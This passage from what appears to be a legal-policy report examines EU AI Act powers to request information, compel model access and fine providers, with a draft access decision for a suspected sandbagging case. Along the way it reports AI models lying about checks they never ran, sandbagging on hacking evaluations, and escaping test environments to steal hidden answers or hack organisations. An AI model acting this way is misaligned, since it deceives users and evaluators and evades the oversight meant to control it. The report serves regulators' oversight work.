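The Commission's usual first step is to request information. Article 91 (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024) lets it ask for the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. In a deception case, it could ask for the results of sandbagging tests, the methods behind them, and the provider's reasons for omitting any tests. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information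 required, and set a deadline. A provider may answer through lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is wrong or misleading.

The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider, either before a request for information or, under Article 92(7), before a request for access. Article 92(7) lists the subjects as the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing that risk. The AI Office can use the dialogue to learn which versions of a model exist and what tests the provider has already run, which helps it decide what access to request. Article 92(7) does not oblige the provider to take part.

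Before any evaluation the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Act requires consultation and does not give the Board a veto. In the text that the European Commission publishes, Article 92(1) then allows an evaluation on either of two grounds:

- **Compliance, under point (a).** The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess whether the provider meets its obligations, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
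- **Systemic risk, under point (b).** It may evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

Point (a) covers every general-purpose model but applies only after a request for information. Documents that a company volunteered do not seem to satisfy it, because the text refers to information gathered under Article 91. The Act does not define when that information is "insufficient". Point (b) covers only models with systemic risk, but its wording would allow the AI Office to rely on it without first requesting information.

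The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission's list of members includes several people who study deception, among them Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations took part in experiments described in the previous section. A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning that it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that an alert needs a simple majority, the relevant facts and a justification. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre, also of Agence Europe. The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office can investigate without an alert, although an alert would make its reasons harder to challenge.

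The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf, with the agreement of one third of its members (20 of 60). This lower threshold makes it the more practical tool when the panel has a suspicion but little evidence.

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can use its powers to request information and access without a formal investigation, before opening any proceedings that may lead to a fine.

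### A model that lies about trivial matters

Suppose an assistant with millions of European users often tells them it has checked a museum's opening hours when it has only guessed, and its records contain no search. This is deception in the ordinary sense, on a large scale.

The museum lies are a weak case of systemic risk. The Code requires that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale. The lies meet only the last condition with any certainty, because their impact is small and much less capable models tell similar lies. They also do not fit harmful manipulation, since the model is not strategically distorting anyone's beliefs about anything important.

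However, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to lie more under pressure, and the Code treats a risk that grows with capability as more likely to be systemic. A model that falsely reports having done small tasks may also falsely tell an engineer that it has run a safety check. The AI Office could investigate that possibility under point (b), but its stated reasons would have to concern the safety check rather than the museum.

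Point (a) can be used only indirectly. Article 55 does not require a model to be honest, so the lies would not themselves put the provider in breach. But a provider of a systemic-risk model must assess risks and their sources, so the AI Office could ask what the provider knew about the model's tendency to lie and how it had assessed that tendency. If the answers left this unclear, the AI Office could then evaluate the model. For a provider outside the systemic-risk category, the AI Office would have almost nothing to ask about, because Article 53 deals with documentation and copyright.

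### A model that hides capabilities from evaluators

If a model scores poorly on hacking tests before release, but users later report that it easily breaks into test networks, one explanation is sandbagging.

Both grounds are much stronger here. A provider that did not try to rule out sandbagging may have breached its duty to evaluate by state-of-the-art methods. The AI Office would ask under Article 91 which methods the provider used. If the provider reported only benchmark scores, with no fine-tuning or comparison with a reduced-safeguard version, the AI Office could say it was unable to assess compliance and proceed under point (a).

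The provider might instead send a full and honest account of good tests, all of which the model had passed by deceiving the testers. The blue team's mistakes in AISI's contest showed that this is a real possibility. Point (a) is then a poor ground for an evaluation, because the provider seems to have complied with the law. Point (b) still fits, since it concerns the risk from the model regardless of what the provider has done. Such deception also bears directly on systemic risk, because hidden hacking ability would undermine the provider's assessment of cyber offence, and a model that deceives its evaluators is a plausible route to loss of control.

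Evidence is the harder problem, because the best proof of sandbagging comes from fine-tuning a model or examining its activations, which the AI Office cannot do until it has a ground for access. Point (b) allows an evaluation "to investigate" systemic risks, so the AI Office does not have to prove deception first, although its request for access must give reasons. Some evidence is available without access, such as a gap between test scores and public performance, or reasoning that a developer has published, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos. The AI Office can also hear from company insiders. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, it has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

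### Models before release and inside the company

Deception testing is most useful before a model's public release, when the AI Office's authority is least certain. Stan reported in August 2026 that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but the wording of the Act gives that reading limited support.

Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both as they stand after the Digital Omnibus, that year's amending law. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so it should not help a company that built its model to sell. Article 2(8) is much wider and exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service.

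A model goes on the Union market when its provider first supplies it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A model sold only in the United States is therefore not on the Union market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider could argue that its unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model and so falls outside the AI Office's powers under Article 92.

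The argument for earlier access starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code likewise commits signatories to assess risk throughout development. These duties would achieve little if they began only at release, but they can be read consistently with the exemption. On that reading, which is probably the safer one, the AI Office can test a model only once it is on the market, but the provider must then be able to show that it evaluated the model properly before release, and the AI Office can examine that work.

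Signatories must finalize their safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalizing it, so the office should have it about a week before release. But the framework describes the company's procedures, so the office could not use it to tell whether the model lies.

Legal grounds are harder still to establish when a company uses a model only internally. It might, for example, run its strongest model for months to write code or conduct research. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes a provider's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could rely on this exclusion, but a regulator could rely on the recital's next sentence, under which models with systemic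 risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the AI Office would still have to explain how a model that never left the company had reached the Union market.

Its position is stronger if the model supports a public product, because the same recital treats a provider's own model as being on the market once the provider builds it into an AI system that it offers to others. For example, a model that secretly reviews customers' requests would be covered even if no customer could interact with it directly.

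Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions", which in the Act means temporary tests of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data on how it performs. A trial with real customers would fit. An agent that leaves a laboratory test by accident, as happened in the summer of 2026, is not an obvious example.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Two of its models had used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to get from their test environment to the internet. According to The Next Web, the aim was to cheat on an evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. That connects the case to deception, because a model that presents stolen answers as its own work misleads evaluators about its ability. Unlike sandbagging, this would have made the models look stronger than they were.

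Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its own models had hacked three organisations (Fortune, 2026). Commission officials said the same day they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office's enforcement powers began two days later.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Not every provider received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that officials had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

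On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent requests for information. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Answers on external evaluation could show whether anyone outside the companies had tested the models for deception, and with what access.

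Lawyers objected that the breaches happened during testing, before the models reached the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats remarks from Euronews in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but maintained that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI breach also affected customers in the EU.

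The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of Article 2(8). The test there is whether the activity came before the model's release, regardless of the harm it caused. A break-in, unlike supplying a model to customers, is not a deliberate commercial act. Scannell's reading of the text seems stronger, at least for a model that no one in the EU could yet use.

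The Commission could also argue that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the matter raised with Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This argument concerns the company's duty under Article 55 and doesn't require treating an escape as a release, although the companies could still reply that the research was exempt. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover tests on a version already on sale in the EU.

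A third approach is for the AI Office to treat the breaches as evidence about the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe. If an unreleased model cheated on its evaluation, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether released models from similar training would do the same, and investigate them under point (b). This would avoid most of the dispute, because the Act plainly covers those models. The AI Office would still need to show why the unreleased model's behaviour is relevant to the released ones.

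The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor what models do. The European Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal investigations. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the Commission was preparing them and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No one had reported an access decision against either company. The requests may be a step towards one, since under point (a) the AI Office can evaluate a model only after finding the information it gathered under Article 91 insufficient. If the replies satisfy the AI Office on compliance, it would have to base an evaluation on systemic risk instead.

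### The separate route for AI systems

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is the working product, such as a chatbot with its interface, instructions and filters, and a model is the component inside it. Some deception comes from the system rather than the model, as when a company instructs an otherwise honest model to deny that it is an AI. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It is one of the few rules in the Act that directly concern what an AI leads its users to believe.

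National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, normally supervise AI systems. Article 74 gives them access to the documentation and data behind high-risk systems, such as those companies use in hiring. To obtain a high-risk system's source code, an authority must make a reasoned request, and the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. The authority must also have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Source code without the weights would still not be enough for most of the tests in the previous section.

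Article 75 gives the AI Office a role when the same company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus became law, Christoph wrote that it would make the AI Office the sole supervisor of such systems and of those that form part of very large online platforms. That would let one authority examine both the product and the model inside it. The proposal also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, so this route to source code may be of little use before then.

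If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about another company's model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The authority receives the information, but the Commission keeps the powers over the model.

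## Writing and enforcing an access decision under the EU AI Act

Once the AI Office has a ground for an evaluation, the Commission can adopt an access decision, which requires the provider to open its model to testing. No access decision was publicly known as of 6 December 2026, when Stanciuc reported on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. One could still exist, because neither Article 92 nor Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires the Commission to publish its access decisions. For now, the best guides to the power are the legal texts and the arguments that industry and safety groups had over the draft regulation in spring 2026.

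### What the decision must contain

In the European Commission's published text, Article 92(3) allows requests for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92(4) requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline for access, and the fines for not providing it. Article 92(5) requires the provider or its representative to comply.

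The European Commission's implementing regulation requires an access decision to specify the means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each reply) and throughput (the number of requests handled in a given time). Throughput matters because a deception test must be repeated enough times to distinguish a consistent pattern from a chance result.

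### The kinds of access

Article 2 of the regulation lists seven kinds of access but defines none of them, so the AI Office would do better to describe the operations it wants to perform than to rely on the labels.

An API is the shallowest kind of access, but the Commission does not have to accept the API that customers use. It can ask for one that returns the model's raw reasoning and log-probabilities, which a request for "API access" alone does not guarantee. Internal access presumably means using the model through the company's own tools, which may offer versions that customers never see, such as one with reduced safeguards.

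Source code can help explain a false or weak answer. If a chatbot does badly on hacking questions, the code may show that a filter intercepts them, or that the software passes them to a weaker model. In either case the model is not sandbagging. Access to the hosting infrastructure, meaning the servers and software that run the model, would let evaluators check that they are testing the version customers use.

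Access to the weights allows the widest range of tests, because anyone who controls them can record activations, fine-tune the model or reset parts of it. The regulation does not specify whether access means a copy on the Commission's machines or permission to work on weights that stay with the provider. The difference matters a great deal for security but much less for deception testing.

The Commission may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". On a natural reading, the system state includes the activations, so evaluators could inspect them with a probe and modify them by steering. Fine-tuning changes the weights before a conversation begins, so a decision that mentioned only the system state might not cover it. The decision should name fine-tuning separately, because that was the test that exposed Cedar, the sandbagging model in AISI's contest.

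The broadest item is the same access the provider's employees have. It is probably also the most useful for a deception test, because the AI Office does not need to know in advance which tools the provider has. If the provider's researchers can query old checkpoints or switch off refusals, evaluators can ask to do the same. The words "not limited to" allow the Commission to ask for more access than employees have.

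The final implementing regulation does not state that the Commission's powers cover versions of a model without safety mitigations, although Uuk (2026) asked for this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute. A provider that has never built a version with reduced safeguards could argue that it has nothing to hand over and no duty to make one. If the evaluators can fine-tune the model, they could try to remove its refusals themselves, but this would use up testing time.

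### Constraints and logging

Providers must ensure that access is free of technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This duty applies directly, so the Commission does not have to foresee every obstacle when it writes the decision. Obvious examples are a low query limit, a connection that removes the reasoning text, and an automatic system that suspends accounts for asking about hacking. A provider might also update the model halfway through the test, which would make earlier and later results hard to compare.

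The Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could track or record its access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this power because a provider could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them. Logging could also compromise later tests even if the provider doesn't intend to cheat. If recorded test questions enter the training data of a later model, that model may recognise them, and an honest answer to a familiar test is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

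Logs also protect the model against theft. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, argued that switching them off would conflict with the duty under Article 55 to keep systemic-risk models secure. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, said a provider without logs could not check whether evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. It proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on.

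The draft, as BSA quoted it, allowed the Commission to have logging measures disabled and removed. The final text drops removal and allows disabling only as far as necessary. Under that limit, the provider could sensibly record who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, but not the questions or answers. The Commission would then need to keep its own full record of the tests, since it may have to prove its findings later.

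### Who carries out the evaluation

AI Office staff can run the evaluation themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92(2). It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list of people who answered such a call, or through the EU's procurement procedures. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. On 1 June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's members, whose experience ranges from frontier AI to technical auditing.

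Article 68(2), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires experts to have particular competence in AI and to be independent of providers. In judging independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. Each expert must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires the declaration to cover the circumstances of close family members too.

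These rules are looser than those for medicines and food. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the previous five. But because so few people can do the work, Uuk proposes accepting people straight from AI companies until August 2028, provided they have no current ties, and tightening the rules afterwards.

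The shortage is especially awkward for deception testing, where some leading specialists work with the companies they would have to evaluate. Apollo Research, for example, ran its experiments on o3 checkpoints together with OpenAI. Excluding everyone with past ties would rule out much of the relevant expertise, so requiring specialists to declare their ties and judging each case individually seems better for now.

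Uuk also wanted evaluators to wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider, so that the prospect of being hired could not soften their findings. The Commission did not adopt this. However, the regulation does require outside advisers who read confidential files for a provider to report, for three years, if they go to work for that provider or a competitor.

CCIA Europe objected to appointing evaluators from the scientific panel, arguing that the panel's task is to warn of risks and that the Act does not assign it evaluations. The legal objection is weak because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to choose evaluators from the panel. The concern about impartiality is more reasonable, because a panel member who voted for a qualified alert might then test whether the alert was right. The panel's rules require the Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise a member's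 other panel work, but they do not address how that work might affect the evaluation.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. A provider may submit reasoned observations about an expert's competence or independence. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert lacks either, which is a high bar.

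The AI Office has few staff of its own for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

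The unit should still be able to run a single evaluation. AISI's blue team examined five models in about six person-weeks of work. Preparation would take longer, because someone has to write the test questions, build a probe and check both on other models. Running several evaluations at once would be difficult, because the unit also has to read the replies to its requests for information.

### From a missed deadline to a fine

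1. **Time limit.** The decision sets the deadline, and the law fixes no minimum. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission weighs the request against any harm to the investigation.
2. **Opening of proceedings.** If the provider does not comply, the Commission may open proceedings that can lead to a fine. Access that is too slow or restricted to be useful could also count as a failure to comply, given the ban on constraints.
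3. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission must tell the provider what it believes happened and allow it to respond.
4. **Reply.** The provider has at least 21 days to send written observations of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The draft had allowed a minimum of 14 days, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks.
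5. **Access to the file.** After the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the evidence. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the Commission's documents in full, but may not pass them on. The Commission's internal documents stay closed.
6. **Fine.** The Commission can impose one if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

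BSA objected that the provider has no right to an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer, both standard in EU competition cases. An oral hearing is hardly needed to decide whether a provider missed a deadline. It might help in a dispute over what a probe's score means, because the provider's engineers could question the evaluators, and 50 pages of text are a poor substitute for that.

Access to the file also makes later testing harder. If the Commission uses particular test questions to prove that a model sandbagged, it will probably have to disclose them in some form. The law allows the documents to be used only in the case, but a careful evaluator would still keep a second set of questions out of the file.

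The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a provider keeps refusing access, the period begins when the refusal ends. For example, if a provider should have given access on 1 March 2027 but does so on 1 June 2027, the Commission can fine it until June 2032. Any further step in the investigation starts the five years again, up to a limit of ten years, which is June 2037 in this example. The period is suspended while the EU's Court of Justice is considering the Commission's decision. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

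The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which may be too slow if the model is dangerous. These measures include keeping a model off the market. There must be an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal of access could count as the apparent infringement, but would not by itself show the urgent risk. Uuk called it arbitrary to allow these measures only before proceedings open, but the Commission kept that restriction.

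Article 101(5) allows the Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but it does not cover the access decision itself. Under the general rules of the EU treaties, a company can ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision addressed to it. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so a provider that thinks the Commission has asked for too much would normally have to give access while it challenges the decision, or risk a fine.

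Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines under the AI Act will not come quickly, and an AI model may be out of date by the time one does. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers in 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

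### The maximum fine for refusing access

Accounts of the maximum fine differ. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing access or ignoring a request for information, and 3% or €15 million for other infringements. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* mentions only the higher figures.

The higher figures are correct for refusing access. In the text that the European Commission publishes, Article 101(1) sets a single ceiling for four kinds of conduct, and point (d) is failure to make a model available for an evaluation under Article 92. The lower figures may come from Article 99, which applies them to misleading information given to national authorities. The formula is:

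maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 5% of its turnover. At a turnover of €500 million, 3% equals the fixed sum of €15 million. Below that, the fixed sum is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. Under the mistaken ceiling, the maximums for the two example providers would have been €200 million and €7.5 million.

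These are upper limits. When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. A provider that delivered access a week late should expect a much smaller fine than one that refused outright.

Even a €600 million fine might not persuade a company to grant access if it expects the evaluation to end in its best model's withdrawal. A penalty that grew with each day of refusal would put more pressure on it. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, but neither sets out when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. Uuk pointed out this gap when the regulation was still a draft, and the final version did not fill it.

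### A draft decision for a suspected case of sandbagging

The model described earlier does badly on hacking tests but, according to customers, easily breaks into test networks. If it were on sale in the EU and its provider had answered a request for information with only benchmark scores, the Commission could consult the AI Board and then adopt a decision along these lines. The figures are illustrative.

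| Part of the decision | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 92(1)(a), because the provider's answers do not show whether it tested for sandbagging; Article 92(1)(b), because a hidden hacking ability may be a systemic risk |
| Purpose | To find out whether the model deliberately underperforms on hacking tests |
| Reasons | The gap between test scores and customers' reports; the lack of any fine-tuning test in the provider's answers |
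| Versions | The release version, unchanged throughout; a reduced-safeguard version of the same model |
| Operations | Query both versions and see raw reasoning and log-probabilities; fine-tune copies on the evaluators' own data; read and alter activations |
| Location | The provider's servers; no copy of the weights leaves them |
| Capacity | At least 800 attempts at a hacking challenge per day |
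| Constraints | No query limits, account suspensions or added filters; no hidden instructions that tell the model about the evaluation |
| Logging | The provider records connections and data volumes, but no questions, answers or fine-tuning data |
| Time limit | Access begins within 10 working days and lasts 30 working days |
| Evaluators | AI Office staff and named independent experts |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to give access |

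The capacity figure comes from the design of the test. Suppose the evaluators have 100 challenges and want ten attempts at each. They test four versions of the model: the release version, the reduced-safeguard version, and two fine-tuned copies of the reduced-safeguard version, one trained on a single correct solution and the other on invented documents about the purpose of the test. That makes 100 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 attempts, which take five days at 800 a day. If a result looks odd, they have time to run everything again.

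The 30-day period is 50% longer than the minimum that the Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations, because testers looking for sandbagging tend to need a follow-up test after each result.

The draft does not ask for a copy of the weights, source code or usage logs. Evaluators can perform all the listed operations on the provider's servers. If the evidence later pointed to a filter outside the model, the Commission could cite that evidence in a further decision requesting the source code. Starting with the narrower request makes the decision easier to defend.

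### Whether the regulation goes further than the Act

The industry groups' main legal argument is that the Commission gave itself powers the legislators had not granted. Article 92(3) mentions APIs and source code, and the implementing regulation adds weights, hosting infrastructure and everything employees can access. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not extend it. BSA adds that the Code of Practice does not require companies to give evaluators the weights.

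The Commission has the stronger argument on whether it can demand model weights. The word "including" in Article 92(3) makes source code an example of "further appropriate technical means and tools". The article is also about access to the model, and it would be strange if the Commission could demand the code that runs the weights but not the weights themselves. Article 92(6) also requires the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations. Uuk welcomed the list as a way to avoid long court battles over what the Act allows.

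BSA's objection to covering hosting infrastructure is stronger. Many providers run their models on another company's cloud and may have no right to give officials access to it. Anyone may be running an open-weight model on servers its developer doesn't know about. BSA wanted the regulation to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the final text contains no such limit. In practice, the Commission could hardly fine a provider for negligently failing to give access to infrastructure that someone else owns. The Commission can download the weights of open-weight models itself, though it might still need the provider for checkpoints or training records.

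BSA also objected to the power to "modify" the system state, arguing that Article 92 allows evaluation, not intervention, and that officials might alter a model in live use. But changing a model and observing the result is a normal way to evaluate it, as in fine-tuning tests. A decision can address the concern about live use by limiting changes to separate copies that no customer uses.

The interim measures look more vulnerable to legal challenge. CCIA Europe argues that the Act and the EU's general product rules provide for such measures against AI systems but not against general-purpose models. Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and an order that keeps a model off the market is hard to describe as either. Uuk defends the power on the precautionary principle, since failures in a model can spread quickly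 to the products built on it. That is a good reason for having the power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. A successful challenge to the interim measures would not necessarily affect the access rules, which rest on Article 92(6).

### Trade secrets and theft

Trade secrecy does not give a provider the right to refuse access. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* does not exempt secret material from an access decision, but it requires authorities, including the Commission, to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, maintain effective cybersecurity, and delete the data once they no longer need it.

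CCIA Europe worried more about later disclosure, because the Commission opens its file to a provider facing a fine, and that file might contain a rival's secrets. The final regulation normally lets only named outside advisers see unredacted documents, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. But a company that has claimed information is confidential has only one week to object if the Commission decides the information may be disclosed. CCIA Europe had asked for extensions in complex cases.

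Companies can also claim confidentiality too broadly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that firms may undermine the Act's transparency duties by labelling basic facts about how a system works as proprietary. The regulation discourages this by allowing the Commission to demand a justification for each document and to treat the information as not confidential if the company provides none.

The most serious practical objection to handing over model weights is the risk of theft. BSA cites a 2024 RAND report that listed 38 ways to attack model weights and described states and organised criminals as likely thieves. A copy in Brussels would give them another target. BSA also fears that governments with weaker security or hostile aims would use the EU's example to demand weights themselves.

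These are good reasons not to move the weights, but not reasons to avoid testing them in place. BSA itself suggests secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the weights, and the results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that probes would work nearly as well there. The weakness is that evaluators must trust the provider to run the right model honestly on its servers. They can check by comparing the model's answers with those of the public version, or by inspecting the infrastructure.

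### Proportionality

CCIA Europe wanted the regulation to make API access the preferred method and any model access a last resort. BSA wanted a compulsory structured dialogue before every request. The Commission accepted neither proposal, but the final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had found that the draft did not link access to purpose in this way.

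Article 74 of the Act treats access to the source code of high-risk systems as a last resort, but Article 92 has no similar rule for investigations of systemic risk and does not rank APIs above other means of access. Even so, Article 78 allows requests only for strictly necessary data, so the Commission should be able to explain why it needs each item listed in a decision.

That explanation depends on the test. Uuk supports access to weights and infrastructure by citing METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR described its 2025 evaluation of o3 as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". But Uuk also says that detecting sandbagging would have required the model's internal reasoning, which an API can return as text without giving access to the weights. AISI's contest is better evidence for deeper access, because the blue team caught Cedar only once the team could fine-tune. A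 decision could cite this result as a specific reason to require fine-tuning access, but not to require a copy of the weights.

### The right against self-incrimination

A provider might argue that granting access forces it to supply evidence that could be used to fine it. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation has a rule on self-incrimination, so the closest guidance comes from competition law. In Orkem (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to hand over documents and facts that help prove an infringement, but may not compel it to admit one in its answers.

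If the courts applied the same rule here, access to a model would probably be lawful, because the weights, like documents already on file, exist whatever the provider chooses to say about them. Even if a model's reasoning reveals that it hid an ability, that reasoning is evidence about a product rather than a confession by the company.

Requiring explanations is more delicate. Evaluators may need an engineer to explain how the internal tools work, which is a factual matter, but an order to explain why the company ignored signs of sandbagging would come much closer to demanding an admission. The Commission can avoid most of this difficulty by limiting the access decision to the model and the help needed to operate it, and by asking for facts about the company's conduct in a separate request for information.

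## Obtaining access by agreement in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's access decision. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and a developer that refuses breaks no law and risks no fine. AISI was not created by statute but is part of central government, which can sign agreements as any organisation can, so it gets whatever access a developer is willing to give. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers.

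### The promised legislation

Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim. More than two years later there was still no such law. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

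The closest thing to a testing power is the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government tabled on 19 October. As Smith reads it, the amendment would apply to AI developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based, and could face sanctions for not complying. Telecompaper describes a narrower aim of understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation must still follow, so the amendment does not yet give AISI a usable power.

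The Cabinet Office had said a week earlier that it would explore using the bill against loss of control. A model that deceives the engineers running a power station might well qualify, but one that lies to ordinary users probably would not.

Ministers seem unwilling to go much further alone. In the BBC interview in which he rejected mandatory testing, Reynolds argued that no single country could pass an AI law (Constantin, 2026). He said frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but it still treated the lack of a statutory access power as a gap to close. The committee is gathering evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

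### From Bletchley and Seoul to the memoranda

AISI's access began with a political promise. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers and a group of governments backed government testing of new models before and after release, but they signed no contract.

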